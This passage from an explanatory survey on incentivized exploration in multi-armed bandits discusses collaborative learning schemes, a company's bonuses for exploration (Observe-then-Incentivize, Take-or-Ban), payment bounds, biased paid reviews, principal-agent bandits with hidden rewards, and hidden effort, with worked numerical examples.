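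Once she has tried B, she gains nothing by hiding the result. Any reward she gave up by trying it is already lost, and if she hid the result, the others would stop sharing with her. The last step deals with a subtler trick, in which a member shows her reward to only some of the others so that they disagree about which arms look promising and who should stay. When everyone passes on everything, they all have the same record and reach the same conclusions.

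The first step is the hardest, because the value of staying depends on who else will stay, now and later. Barnea and colleagues work backwards from the last round. For each possible record, they check whether every member would gain by staying if the whole group continued. If not, they try smaller and smaller groups until they find one whose members would all gain by staying. The scheme is "optimistic" because it always picks the largest such group. If everybody follows the rules, the forecasts of who will stay are correct.

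Members explore because they receive the others' results in the same round, not in return for favours in a later one. So the scheme doesn't unravel from the end, as turn-taking does when somebody has the last turn. Nobody will explore in the final round, because no choice comes after it, but in the example members still try B with only one further use to come. Exploration ends when too few rounds remain to make it worthwhile, and a group algorithm that requires more exploration at that point will lose its members. All members must therefore know when the last round is, which the users in Shi and colleagues' trial don't.

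### What the scheme achieves and what it needs

Barnea and colleagues prove that CAOS is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can gain by breaking the rules if the others follow them. After a violation, however, members may have different information and disagree about who is still in the group. To handle this, an extended version begins each round by having every agent say whether it knows of a past violation. If any agent does, they all stop collaborating for good. At least two agents know of any violation, so neither can keep it secret by denying it. This makes the scheme an equilibrium after every possible history, but in practice a single lost message could end the collaboration.

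The best results are for group algorithms that give everyone the same arm in each round. No member then has higher regret, on average, than if the whole group had followed the algorithm unconditionally. With UCB, a member's regret is at most of order

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{a}\frac{\log T}{m\,\Delta_a}\Bigr]+K,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the amount by which arm $a$ falls short of the best one, and the sum is over the inferior arms. Apart from the $K$, this is a lone learner's bound divided by the number of members. The average is over everything the agents think possible at the start. If that includes gaps arbitrarily close to zero, the average can be infinite, in which case the bound is useless. Thompson sampling, in which agents draw one possible state of the world at random from their current beliefs and take the arm that would be best in it, avoids this problem. Its bound is of order $\sqrt{KT/m}+K$,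 up to logarithmic factors.

A group can cover more arms if members take different ones, but some may then get worse assignments than others. Barnea and colleagues imagine ten agents who would each have a regret of $R$ alone. A group algorithm picks one of them at random to bear a regret of $2R$, while the other nine share another $2R$ between them. Before the draw, each expects a regret of only $0.4R$. But once an agent is chosen, she prefers to leave. The algorithm then picks another from those who remain, who also leaves, and so on until everyone is alone with a regret of $R$. For such algorithms, Barnea and colleagues can guarantee only that no member does worse, on average, than someone who got the worst assignment in every round. This guarantee is still useful when the assignments are not too unequal. If members divide up the arms and drop each one when it is clearly inferior, regret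 again falls in proportion to $1/m$.

All of this depends on members being able to check one another's results. Barnea and colleagues suggest that the environment could sign each action and reward, which is plausible for software but not for a user's enjoyment of a product. If a user could invent results, she would take A and report a made-up outcome for B, free-riding on the others while giving them false data. Barnea and colleagues leave this problem open.

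The agents must also agree on much more than people usually do. If they start with different beliefs, they may disagree about which arm the algorithm requires or whether another member should want to stay. If their tastes differ, one member's result may be of little use to another. Each agent also has to know the best rule for a lone agent, because the proof compares every deviation with it, and calculate the value of staying over all possible future results. A simpler version checks only whether everyone wants to continue and dissolves the group if anyone doesn't. It has the same regret guarantees and avoids the search through smaller groups, but it still requires the calculation over future results. Software agents with a common design might meet these requirements in small problems. People are most likely to benefit from the scheme's order of events, in which members show that they have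 done their share before they see anyone else's results.

A company that watches such a group may learn less than it would from people who work alone. In the proof for UCB, the whole group pulls an inferior arm at most about $8\log T/\Delta_a^2$ times, plus at most one extra pull per member. Apart from those extra pulls, this is the bound for a single UCB learner. Members have lower regret because they don't repeat one another's trials of poor products. A company that wants as much data as possible on those products does better to keep its users apart.

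## A principal who watches first and pays later

Even when a company keeps its users apart, each user tries a product only as often as suits her, so the company has to offer her something to try it more. Shi and colleagues work out how to do this with bonuses, in a trial where users have different tastes and stay for a long time. In their method, *Observe-then-Incentivize*, the company first waits to see what it learns without paying, then offers bonuses. They call the observations that users make for their own benefit *free pulls*.

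### The two halves of the trial

Suppose $M$ users each choose one of $K$ products in every round of a $T$-round trial. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each user has her own average reward for each product. The company wants to find the product with the highest average reward across all $M$ users. In the first half of the trial, it offers no bonuses and records what users choose and the rewards they get.

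By waiting until halfway to pay, the company misses few of the trials the learner would make for free. The number of times a consistent learner tries a product she doesn't prefer grows like the logarithm of time, so over 100,000 rounds she makes about 94 percent of these trials in the first half. If the company paid from the start, it would pay for many trials she was going to make anyway. At the halfway point, it still has 50,000 rounds in which to buy any trials it lacks.

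*Incentivizing Exploration with Returning Agents* makes a similar case for waiting when the conflict comes from different information rather than different tastes. An agency hires contractors to catch Burmese pythons in the Florida Everglades. Each contractor knows only the results of her own surveys, while the agency sees everyone's, so they may disagree about what she should do next. If the agency always pays her to do what it prefers, it can pay too much, because further surveys would often have changed her mind.

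At the halfway point the company's data are very uneven. Suppose one user gets 0.89 on average from a product and has used it 40,000 times, while another gets 0.01 from it and has used it 30 times. If the company pooled all these results, it would give the product a score of 0.89, although the average across the two users is 0.45. It therefore works out an average $\hat\mu_{k,m}$ for each product $k$ and user $m$, and then averages over users. If user $m$ has tried product $k$ a total of $N_{k,m}$ times, the product's score and its margin of error are

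$$\hat\mu_k=\frac1M\sum_{m}\hat\mu_{k,m},\qquad \mathrm{CB}_k=\frac1M\sqrt{\Bigl(\sum_{m}\frac1{N_{k,m}}\Bigr)\log\frac{KT}{\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of error that the company will accept. (Shi and colleagues use this margin in their simulations, but their proof needs a wider one.) The user with the fewest trials largely determines how wide the margin is. If one of two users has tried a product 10,000 times and the other 25 times, the score is no more precise than if each had tried it 50 times.

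In every round of the second half, the company rules out any product whose score plus margin is lower than another product's score minus margin. It then picks the remaining product with the widest margin and offers a bonus to the user who has tried it least if she tries it next, since her result will narrow the margin most. The other users choose as they like, and the company keeps recording their results. It stops paying when one product remains. If several remain at the end of the trial, it names the one with the highest score.

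### Why a user accepts the bonus

Each bonus is worth 1, equal to the highest possible reward. So even a user who averages 0.01 from the offered product and 0.89 from her favourite earns more in that round by accepting, 1.01 against 0.89. But a long-lived user also thinks about later rounds, and she may want to test something else first. If she refused, she would still be first in line for the next offer, because the company pays whoever has the fewest trials. Shi and colleagues therefore add a rule they call *Take-or-Ban*, under which the company bans any user who refuses a bonus.

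They prove that it is then in a user's interest to accept every offer. Suppose a ban takes away only her later bonuses. If she accepts an offer, she can still follow the plan that would have been best for the rest of the trial had she refused, but one round late. She loses the plan's last round, which is worth at most 1, and the bonus makes up for it. She also gets the reward from the product, whatever she learns from it, and the chance of more bonuses. This holds whenever the trial ends, so she doesn't need to know when that is. If the ban shut her out of the trial altogether, she would lose even more by refusing.

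### What the company pays

Since every bonus is worth 1, total spending equals the number of trials the company buys. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which product $k$ falls short of the best one on average across users or, for the best product itself, its lead over the runner-up. If the users are consistent learners and the trial is long enough, Shi and colleagues prove that the company names the best product with probability at least $1-\delta$. They put its expected spending at no more than the order of

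$$\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\Bigl[\frac{\log(KT/\delta)}{M\Delta_k^2}+\frac{\log\log(KT/\delta)}{\Delta_k^2}-\min\Bigl\{\frac T2,\ \frac{\log(T/2)}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_{k,m},\mu_{*,m})}\Bigr\}\Bigr]^+ .$$

The first two terms count the trials of product $k$ that the company needs from user $m$, and the last counts those she makes for free. The plus sign sets a negative difference to zero, because one user's spare trials don't make up for another's missing ones.

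The first term is the user's share of the total number of trials needed. Halving the margin between products quadruples that total. The $M$ users divide the trials, so each user's share falls as more people join.

The last term is the Lai-Robbins minimum at the halfway point, where $\mu_{*,m}$ is the average reward from the user's favourite. She makes many free trials of products she likes almost as much as her favourite and few of products she likes much less. The divergence is zero for the favourite, so the formula caps her trials of it at $T/2$, one for each round up to the halfway point.

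The middle term arises because a user may drop a product after a run of bad luck, so the number of results she leaves depends on what those results were. The company therefore needs a margin of error that is valid for every number of trials each user might have made, which makes the margin wider. This term grows extremely slowly with $T$, but it doesn't shrink as more users join.

The proof of this bound has a gap. Spending depends on how far each user falls short of what the company needs, but Shi and colleagues replace the average shortfall with the shortfall of a user who makes the average number of free trials. Suppose the company needs 20 trials from a user who is equally likely to make none or 40. She makes 20 on average, so the formula puts the cost at zero. But half the time the company has to buy all 20, so it should expect to buy 10 on average. The formula can underestimate spending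 when the number of free trials varies a lot.

Their second theorem doesn't have this problem. It assumes that users follow UCB with $\alpha$ at least 1.5, and it bounds spending with high probability, not on average. With 120 users, 30 products and 100,000 rounds, the bound holds with probability at least 86 percent. But it counts only the free trials that a UCB user is almost certain to make. As with the earlier UCB bounds, these are far fewer than she typically makes.

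### Two users with opposite tastes

In the example from the first section, the three products give one user average rewards of 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01, and give the other 0.01, 0.47 and 0.89. The middle product is best by 0.02 when averaged over both users, but it is neither user's favourite.

Suppose every use either succeeds or fails. The divergence between success rates of 0.47 and 0.89 is 0.53, and $\log(50{,}000)$ is 10.8, so the asymptotic minimum is about 20 free trials of the middle product per user by the halfway point. For the product a user likes least, it is about 5. Because the middle product's lead is only 0.02, the company needs on the order of $1/0.02^2$, or 2,500, trials. If the two users split 2,500 trials evenly, the middle product's score would have a standard error of 0.01, half of its lead. With 20 trials each, the standard error is 0.08, four times the lead.

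The asymptotic minimum is only a guide to what users do. By the estimate from the earlier UCB example, users who follow UCB with $\alpha=2$ would each try the middle product about 120 times by the halfway point. That still leaves a standard error of 0.03, so the company has to buy most of the trials it needs. It pays a bonus of 1 for each, more than twice the 0.42 that a user gives up on average when she takes the middle product instead of her favourite.

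Shi and colleagues simulated trials of 100,000 rounds and repeated them 100 times. With bonuses, the company identified the right product. They also tried a looser version of the scheme, in which users accepted only 80 percent of offers and the company never banned anyone. The company still named the right product every time and spent slightly less. This suggests the scheme can do without the ban if users are easygoing. But these users refused at random, and the ban is meant to deter people who refuse because they expect to gain by refusing.

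### Why a crowd makes exploration cheaper

Now suppose that 124 people take part, 62 with each of the two tastes. If each tries the middle product 20 times for her own benefit, the company gets about 2,500 free trials and, by this rough count, no longer has to pay for any. As more people join, the number of trials the company needs stays about the same, while the number of free trials keeps growing. Shi and colleagues conclude that exploration can become almost free for the company when enough learners take part.

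Their simulations with 30 products support this. They started from averages that ran from 0.40 to 0.545 in steps of 0.005, drew each user's own averages at random around these with a standard deviation of 0.1, and kept the cases in which the best product led by about 0.005. With more than about 120 users, the company didn't have to pay anything.

The lead is smaller here than in the two-user example, but tastes are also much less opposed. The best product trails an average user's favourite by roughly 0.15. A UCB user would try a product with that gap about 960 times in the first half, compared with about 120 times for a gap of 0.42. The company therefore gets many more trials without paying for them when tastes differ mildly than when they differ strongly, because people keep going back to products they like nearly as much as their favourite.

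The theorem supports the claim much more weakly, because of the term that doesn't shrink with the number of users. In the proof this term has a constant of 64. For the two-taste example with a required confidence of 95 percent, it comes to some 440,000 trials of each product from every user. The free trials of the middle product would eventually exceed that, since $\log T$ outgrows $\log\log T$, but only once the number of rounds had about half a million digits. The evidence that exploration is almost free over a realistic number of rounds therefore comes from the simulation. Shi and colleagues left the term out of the simulation's margin of error because they found that it did little good in practice and sometimes made the results worse. They leave open whether a proof could do without it.

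### Time, visible rewards and a credible ban

A phone that picked a channel once a second would finish 100,000 rounds in 28 hours, but a person who chose a product once a day would need 274 years. Shortening the run to 1,000 rounds only lowers the asymptotic minimum number of free trials for the middle product from 20 per user to 12. It also leaves the company just 500 rounds in which to pay, and since the company makes one offer per round, two users can't supply the 2,500 trials it needs.

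The company must also see each user's reward from a product, since it scores the product by averaging those rewards. In some other models, the principal can't see them. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (2024), for example, the principal sees which arm the agent plays but not the agent's reward. Such a company could tell that a user had gone back to her favourite, but not whether she liked the middle product nearly as much or hardly at all. It could ask her, but it would have to rely on her to answer honestly.

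Users are more likely to believe the company will ban them when it has many users. The company wants the best product for all its users, so when it bans someone it loses data that it needs. If it had only two users, a ban would leave it with the tastes of only one, and a user who realized this might refuse a bonus and expect another offer. A company with thousands of users can ban one and lose very little.

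A user can also exploit the scheme without refusing an offer. If she knows that the company will later pay for whatever data it lacks, she has a reason to neglect the middle product in the first half. Each time she takes her favourite instead, she gains 0.42 on average, and she may leave the company one more trial to buy from her later. If the company buys that trial, she gets 1.47 in a round where her favourite would have given her 0.89. The ban doesn't deter this, because the company can't tell deliberate neglect from a lack of interest. She does give up what she would have learned from the middle product, but that is worth little to her once she is fairly sure it isn't her favourite. The formula counts the free trials of a user who doesn't think about this or doesn't know how the scheme works.

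### Users who quit or copy

The theorem also assumes that users never entirely stop trying a product, and it doesn't account for what they could learn from one another. Earlier models suggest what would happen without these assumptions, but the argument below combines results from different models and isn't a theorem about any of them.

A user who discounts the future eventually drops an uncertain product for good, so she explores without a bonus only a limited number of times, however long the company waits. Bonuses still work on her, because accepting one delays the rest of her plan by only one round. Since no round is worth more than 1, she loses no more from the delay than she gains from the bonus. But if she stops exploring long before the trial is half over, the company gains nothing by waiting until then and should start paying as soon as she stops.

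More users can make up for each one stopping early if they work separately, as a second researcher could for the company that wanted more data on the new method. This works only if each user wants to explore at the start. A user who gets two uses does better to choose product A both times than to try B first, so even a million such users would supply no free trials of B.

Copying is more damaging, because additional users then bring in very little new information. Jung and colleagues showed that someone who can watch a learner with the same tastes needs to try an inferior product only a limited number of times. If each group of 62 people with the same taste relied on one member to explore and the rest hardly tried the middle product, the free trials of it would fall from about 2,500 to little more than 40. The company would then have to pay for nearly all the data, as it does with two users.

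Differences in taste give the company some protection because they make copying harder. A user who doesn't know who shares her tastes must explore more herself. The company would therefore benefit from keeping results and tastes private, particularly among users who want the same things.

### When every product is somebody's favourite

Differences in taste can give a company free data, even when each person chooses only once. *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users* (Chen, Frazier and Kempe, 2018) studies myopic users who arrive one at a time and see estimates drawn from everyone's earlier results. Each product has several attributes, such as battery life and camera quality, and users weight them differently. The company knows how these weights vary across the population, but not any individual's weights. It offers payments for products that few people have tried and that the next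 user is unlikely to choose without being paid. It aims to keep both the users' regret and its own payments low.

The crucial assumption is that every product is the favourite of at least a fraction $p$ of users. Once the estimates are good enough, every product regularly attracts users who choose it for their own benefit, and their results add to the record. With $N$ products, Chen and colleagues prove that total payments are at most of order $N^2e^{2/p}$, which doesn't grow with the number of users, $T$. Regret is at most of order $N\log^3 T + Ne^{2/p}$. If there are finitely many kinds of taste, the company can keep regret below a fixed number however many users arrive, whereas in a standard bandit problem regret must grow like $\log T$.

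The fixed part can still be very large. The $N$ products can't each be the favourite of more than $1/N$ of users, so $p$ is at most $1/N$ and $e^{2/p}$ is at least $e^{2N}$. That is about 400 for three products and 485 million for ten. When the company knows $p$, or when there are finitely many kinds of taste, Chen and colleagues can replace this factor with a polynomial in $N$ and $1/p$, which grows much more slowly.

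Their assumption rules out the case where the best product overall is nobody's favourite, which causes the most trouble in Shi and colleagues' trial. Such a product wouldn't matter to Chen and colleagues, because users have no regret if they all get their favourites, but it matters to a company that has to choose one product for everyone.

The two models also differ in how much one person's experience reveals about another's. In Chen and colleagues' model, anyone who tries a phone helps to measure its battery life and camera, and everyone can weight the results by her own preferences. A user's rewards in Shi and colleagues' model give no information about anyone else's, so the company needs data on each serious contender from every user.

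Suppose the company could measure the products' attributes in the two-taste example. The three products might score 0.89, 0.47 and 0.01 on the first attribute and 0.01, 0.47 and 0.89 on the second, and each of the original users cares about only one attribute. A user who cared equally about both would value the products at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, so she would prefer the middle one. Once a few users like her had learned enough to tell that they preferred it, they could supply the missing data for free.

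Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration for Free*, apply the same principle to agents who cooperate. An agent can pull her own best arm without regret and share the results with others for whom that arm is inferior. They prove a lower bound on the group's regret and give an algorithm that matches it up to a constant factor. An arm that is best for one agent and inferior for others adds nothing to this bound. The two users with opposite tastes could spare each other some trials this way, but neither could try the middle product without a loss.

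## What payments for exploration cost

In the two-taste trial, the company paid a user a bonus of 1 to try the middle product, although she gave up only 0.42 on average by doing so. It used a flat bonus because that was certain to be enough. A company that knows what a user expects from each product can offer her just the difference. Without that information, it has to search for the right amount or pay for results instead, and both can cost more.

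### Paying the difference

In *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, Bimpikis and Papanastasiou describe a customer choosing between two providers. Provider A has eight good reviews and two bad ones, and provider B has one of each. Judging by the share of good reviews, she expects 0.80 from A and 0.50 from B, so a payment of 0.30 is just enough to make her try B. If B does well, its share rises to 0.67 and the next trial costs 0.13. If B does badly, its share falls to 0.33 and the next trial costs 0.47. With B's share at 0.50, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the next trial costs 0.30 on average and the company can't expect the price to fall.

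Frazier and colleagues use this payment rule in their model of myopic users who see the full public record. The company wants a high total reward for all users, but a reward one round later counts only $\gamma$ times as much to it, where $\gamma$ is less than 1. If it could choose for the users, it would follow the Gittins index and get the highest possible total. Suppose it can spend at most a fraction $b$ of that total on payments. As Bimpikis and Papanastasiou report, Frazier and colleagues proved that it can secure a share $\alpha$ of the total, whatever the arms are like, if and only if

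$$\sqrt{1-\alpha}+\sqrt{b}>\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma=0.9$, the company can be sure of only 10 percent of the highest possible reward without payments. With a budget of 10 percent of that reward, it can get as close as it likes to 60 percent, and with a budget of 40 percent, it can get close to 90 percent. It would need a budget of 90 percent to be sure of the full reward.

### Why the last part costs so much

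The limit comes from a family of problems called "diamonds in the rough", which *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) also uses. Suppose an old product is worth 1 per use and the supply of new products is endless. Nearly all the new ones are worthless, but a few are so good that the average new product is worth 0.25 per use. A user therefore wants a payment of 0.75 to try one. A trial is worth more to the company than to the user, because everyone can keep using a good product once somebody finds it. With $\gamma=0.9$, a permanent gain is worth ten times as much as a gain in a single round, so a trial is worth 2.5 to the company, compared with 1 for another use of the old product.

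If the company could make every user explore, it would get 2.5 per round. A budget of 10 percent of that is 0.25 per round, enough to pay one user in three. The company then gets 2.5 from a third of its users and 1 from the rest, an average of 1.5, or 60 percent of 2.5. No other scheme with this budget could do better here, because none could buy more trials.

Now suppose the new products are worth 0.99 on average. Users still won't try them unpaid, although a trial is now worth 9.9 to the company. Without payments, the company gets about a tenth of what it could, but a payment of 0.01 is enough to persuade a user to try one. Small budgets improve the guarantee so much because small payments are enough in the cases where a company that pays nothing loses most.

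For other problems, Frazier and colleagues let the company choose at random whether to pay. Let $x$ be the expected reward of the arm that the next user would choose unpaid, and $y$ that of the arm the company wants her to try. With probability $p$ the company leaves her alone, and otherwise it pays her $x-y$. If it counts each unit of payment as a loss of $\lambda$, the round is worth

$$px+(1-p)\bigl[y-\lambda(x-y)\bigr]=y+(x-y)\bigl[p-\lambda(1-p)\bigr].$$

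When $p=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the last bracket is zero. The extra reward from users who choose for themselves then exactly covers the payments to the others, and each round is worth $y$, as if the company were carrying out its own plan. The plan takes longer because it advances only when the company pays. Through this delay, the company loses at most a fraction $p\gamma$ of the best possible total. In the example, $p$ is two thirds.

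This guarantee covers every possible problem, so a company with ordinary products may do much better. It also treats payments as a limited budget and doesn't subtract them from the reward. A company that does subtract them can be sure of $1-\gamma/2$ of the best possible total, or 55 percent when $\gamma=0.9$.

In Han and colleagues' model, users value money differently. A professional photographer may need a much larger discount than an amateur to buy an untested camera. If the company knows how much each user values money, it does best to pay only those who value it most, because they will explore for smaller payments. If it can't tell users apart, it can make everyone the same offer and let them decide, but then it pays some of them more than they needed. Han and colleagues prove that better information about users never lowers the share of the reward that the company can guarantee.

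### Payments over a long trial

The total payment is very different when the company gives the millionth user the same weight as the first. *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation* (Wang and Huang, 2018) studies such a company. Its users have no prior beliefs and choose the arm with the highest total of average reward so far and any payment offered. The company uses UCB to pick the arm it wants each user to take. If that arm doesn't have the highest average, the company pays her the difference between the highest average and that arm's average.

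These payments differ from regret because they depend on the arms' observed average rewards, while regret depends on the true averages. Suppose one arm has a true average reward of 0.9 and another 0.1, but after twenty observations their records happen to show the opposite. A user who takes the worse arm adds 0.8 to the regret, and the company pays her nothing. To get her to take the better arm, the company has to pay her 0.8, the difference between the observed averages.

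Over time the two measures come together. A consistent strategy has to keep trying each inferior arm, and by then the best arm usually has the better record, so each trial costs roughly the true gap. Wang and Huang use this to construct problems in which any consistent strategy must pay at least the order of

$$\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i\log T}{\mathrm{KL}_i},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between arm $i$ and the best arm, $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the divergence between them, and the sum is over the inferior arms. Regret has a lower bound of the same order, so in these problems a company can't keep regret low and also pay much less than that.

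Wang and Huang prove that if the company uses UCB, its total payments over $T$ users are at most $\sum_i 16\log T/\Delta_i$ plus a constant. UCB picks an arm with a lower average only if the arm's uncertainty bonus makes up the difference, so the payment is never larger than that bonus. As the company collects more results for an arm, the bonus shrinks, and so does the maximum payment.

For products that satisfy users 60 and 30 percent of the time, the bound on total payments is about 750 over a million users. The likely total is only around 90, because by the earlier estimate UCB selects the worse product about 300 times in a million, at 0.30 each time. The same million users would get roughly 600,000 satisfying uses, so the payments are negligible by comparison. In the worst case of Frazier and colleagues, however, the payments are a large share of the reward, because a company with $\gamma=0.9$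 cares mainly about the next ten or twenty users and has little time to recover what it spends.

### Reviews from paid users

All these sums assume that users report their rewards honestly. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites industry research which found that customers who get a discount tend to give higher ratings. Paying people to try a poor product could therefore make it look good, and later customers might keep buying it after the payments stop.

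Liu and colleagues assume that payment biases a user's report upward. The bias is zero without a payment and grows by at most $l$ for every unit of payment. With $l=1$, a user who is paid 0.30 might rate the product up to 0.30 too high. Neither the company nor later users can separate the bias from the true reward.

Total payments and regret still grow only like $\log T$. Under UCB, the payment is never larger than the arm's bonus for uncertainty, so the bias is limited too. After $n$ uses of an arm, Liu and colleagues show that the bias in its average is at most

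$$2l\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}},$$

which is $2l$ times the bonus. The bias therefore acts like extra uncertainty, which more data reduce. With $l=1$, the main term in the bound on regret is four times as large as without bias, and the main terms in the bound on payments are twice as large.

The result depends on small payments causing only small biases. Suppose any discount, however small, makes a user add 0.35 to her rating. Paid users would then give the 30 percent product an average score of 0.65, above the better product's 0.60. Each time unpaid reviews lowered its score below 0.60, the company might pay for another trial, which would raise it again. A flat bonus like the one Shi and colleagues use carries a similar risk, because it doesn't shrink as data come in. The company could give paid reviews less weight, but it has few unpaid reviews of a product that hardly anyone chooses without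 being paid.

### When the user's opinions are hidden

Often there is no public record, and each user knows only how much she has enjoyed the products herself. In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff study a company that deals repeatedly with one such user. She keeps a running average $\hat\mu_a$ of her own rewards from each product $a$. In every round, the company announces a bonus $\pi_a$ for each product, and she chooses the product with the highest $\hat\mu_a+\pi_a$. The company sees her choice and gets its own reward, but never sees her rewards or averages.

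To get her to take product $a$, the company has to make $\hat\mu_a+\pi_a$ at least as high as her best average, so the smallest sufficient bonus is

$$\pi_a^*=\max_b\hat\mu_b-\hat\mu_a.$$

The bonus must be slightly larger if she might break a tie the other way. The company wants to maximize its own average reward, $\theta_a$, minus the bonus, which at the smallest bonus is $\theta_a+\hat\mu_a-\max_b\hat\mu_b$. The last term is the same for every product, so the company does best with the product that has the highest combined value for itself and the user. Suppose her averages for three products are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the company earns 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 from them. It should pay her 0.1 to take the second and keep 0.3. The third earns it more, but it would have to pay her 0.4 to take it and would keep only 0.2.

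The company has to find these bonuses by trial and error. It can offer 0.5 for a product, then go lower if she accepts and higher if she refuses, halving the range each time. If her averages did not change, twenty offers would determine the bonus to within a millionth.

The bonus a customer needs to try a product can change each time she refuses, because she uses another product instead and her average for that one changes. Suppose her favourite has satisfied her 6 times out of 10 and the product on offer 3 times out of 10, so she needs a bonus of 0.30, and the company has narrowed the range to between 0.25 and 0.31. It offers 0.28. She refuses and uses her favourite, which satisfies her again. Her favourite's average rises to 0.64, so she now needs 0.34, which is above the range the company is searching.

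Liu and Ratliff therefore have the company follow every refusal by repeating the last offer she accepted. If she refuses that as well, the company ends the search and adds a margin for how far her averages may have moved. A search takes at most 40 rounds in a trial of a million. Its error is at most

$$\frac4T+\frac{\lceil\log_2T\rceil}{N_a}+\frac{2}{\min_iN_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times she has used product $i$. If she has used every product 10,000 times, that is about 0.002. If she has used one of them only ten times, it is about 0.2, because that product's average can still jump and become her highest.

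A company that chose products for itself could drop the bad ones, but here it has to keep paying the learner to use them now and then so that her opinion of them stays stable. The rest of the time, it pays her to use the promising products equally often. To compare them, it offers a bonus for each that includes its own estimate of $\theta_a$, so that she picks the one with the highest combined value. It gives the product under test a small advantage, and if she still picks another, it moves the tested product to the bad group.

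Liu and Ratliff measure regret against a company that knows its own average rewards and the smallest sufficient bonuses in every round. With $K$ products, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$ over a long trial. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every problem, so this bound can be improved by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log(KT)}$. The bound rises to about $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ if the user sometimes ignores the offers and explores for herself. A refusal may then mean only that she was curious, so the company repeats its searches and tests, and drops a product only if she passes it over in most of the repetitions. Liu and Ratliff assume that her chance of exploring falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$, up to a constant factor the company knows. With a factor of 1, her chance of exploring in the ten-thousandth round is at most about 3 percent.

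### What the company can assume about the user

Other work on this problem assumes that the user already knows her own average rewards and only the company has to learn. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) makes this assumption, and according to Liu and Ratliff, so does *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024). Under this assumption, the user's choices never mislead the company, and a bonus that has worked once will work again.

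*When the Agent Learns Too* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) lets the agent learn as well as the principal. In one application, an electricity company pays another firm to reserve battery capacity, and neither knows in advance how profitable the contracts will be. The principal estimates the agent's rewards from choices alone. If an agent takes $a$ when $b$ was also on offer, and chooses correctly, then $\mu_a+\pi_a\ge\mu_b+\pi_b$, so $\mu_a-\mu_b$ is at least $\pi_b-\pi_a$. Each choice adds inequalities like this, and the principal looks for the rewards that violate them least.

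Dogan and colleagues let the agent learn by any method, provided it doesn't choose wrongly too often. According to Liu and Ratliff, this assumes that the agent picks the truly best option except with a small probability that falls over time. An agent that relies on the average rewards it has seen may not meet this condition, because a run of bad luck can mislead it for a long time. Dogan and colleagues show that a simple exploring rule does meet it, but Liu and Ratliff object that the agent and the principal would then have to use matching algorithms.

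The table shows how fast the principal's regret can grow with the number of rounds, leaving out logarithms and the number of arms.

| Source | How the agent chooses | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* | Knows her average rewards | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Scheid and colleagues | Knows her average rewards | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Dogan and colleagues | Picks the truly best option, with ever rarer mistakes | $T^{11/12}$ |
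| Liu and Ratliff | Goes by her running averages | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Liu and Ratliff | Goes by her running averages, but sometimes explores | $T^{2/3}$ |

Over a million rounds, $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $T^{11/12}$ is about 316,000. Liu and Ratliff's method reduces regret to about $T^{1/2}$ for the agent in Dogan and colleagues' model too, so she isn't that much harder to deal with.

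*Learning to mitigate externalities*, a second 2024 paper by Scheid and others, assumes that the agent's learning algorithm keeps regret low over any stretch of rounds with fixed bonuses. Liu and Ratliff point out that this assumption excludes a user who chooses only by her average results. As with early reviews, one lucky result with a poor product can keep her away from a better one permanently, unless the company offers her a large enough bonus to try it.

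These users don't consider how their answers affect later offers. Suppose one did, and refused everything below 0.90 although 0.30 was enough for her. She would lose 0.01 by turning down 0.31, but if the company concluded that she needed 0.90, she would gain about 0.60 in every later round in which it paid her. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies this harder problem, in which the agent looks ahead and has private information, and the principal sees neither the agent's rewards nor the formula behind them.

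### When effort is hidden

In these models, the company can at least see which product the user takes. Han and colleagues show that a principal who sees only agents' rewards can't get them to pull the optimal arms. Their example is a funding agency that can't tell whether a scientist followed an ambitious plan or got her result by chance. Economists study this as a problem of hidden effort, which gets harder when the project lasts more than one period.

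Suppose a company hires a researcher to test a method that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A year's work on a sound method has an even chance of producing a breakthrough, and an unsound method never produces one. The work costs her 1 a year, because she could spend the time on something else. The company can see breakthroughs but not whether she is working, so it pays only for a breakthrough, and it needs only one. Neither the company nor the researcher discounts the future.

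If the project lasts one year, her chance of success is 1/4, so a bonus of 4 just covers her cost. Suppose the company gives her a second year if the first one fails. After a year of honest work without success, the probability that the method is sound is 1/3, so her chance of success in the second year is 1/6 and the bonus for that year has to be 6.

Like the idle team member discussed earlier, a researcher who secretly did nothing in the first year is now more optimistic than the company. She still gives the method even odds, while the company's belief has fallen to 1/3. Her chance of success in the second year is 1/4, so the bonus of 6 is worth 1.5 to her, and she gains 0.5 after the cost of her work. She will work in the first year only if she gains at least as much by working, so the company has to raise the first-year bonus from 4 to 6. The extra 0.5 is her *rent*, the amount she gets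 beyond the cost of her work because the company can't see whether she works.

The rent makes the company stop too early. If a breakthrough is worth 8, the second year is worthwhile, since a 1/6 chance of 8 is worth 1.33 and the work costs 1. But a second year raises the project's expected value to the company from 2 to 3 and her expected pay from 1 to 2.25, so the company does better to end the project after one year.

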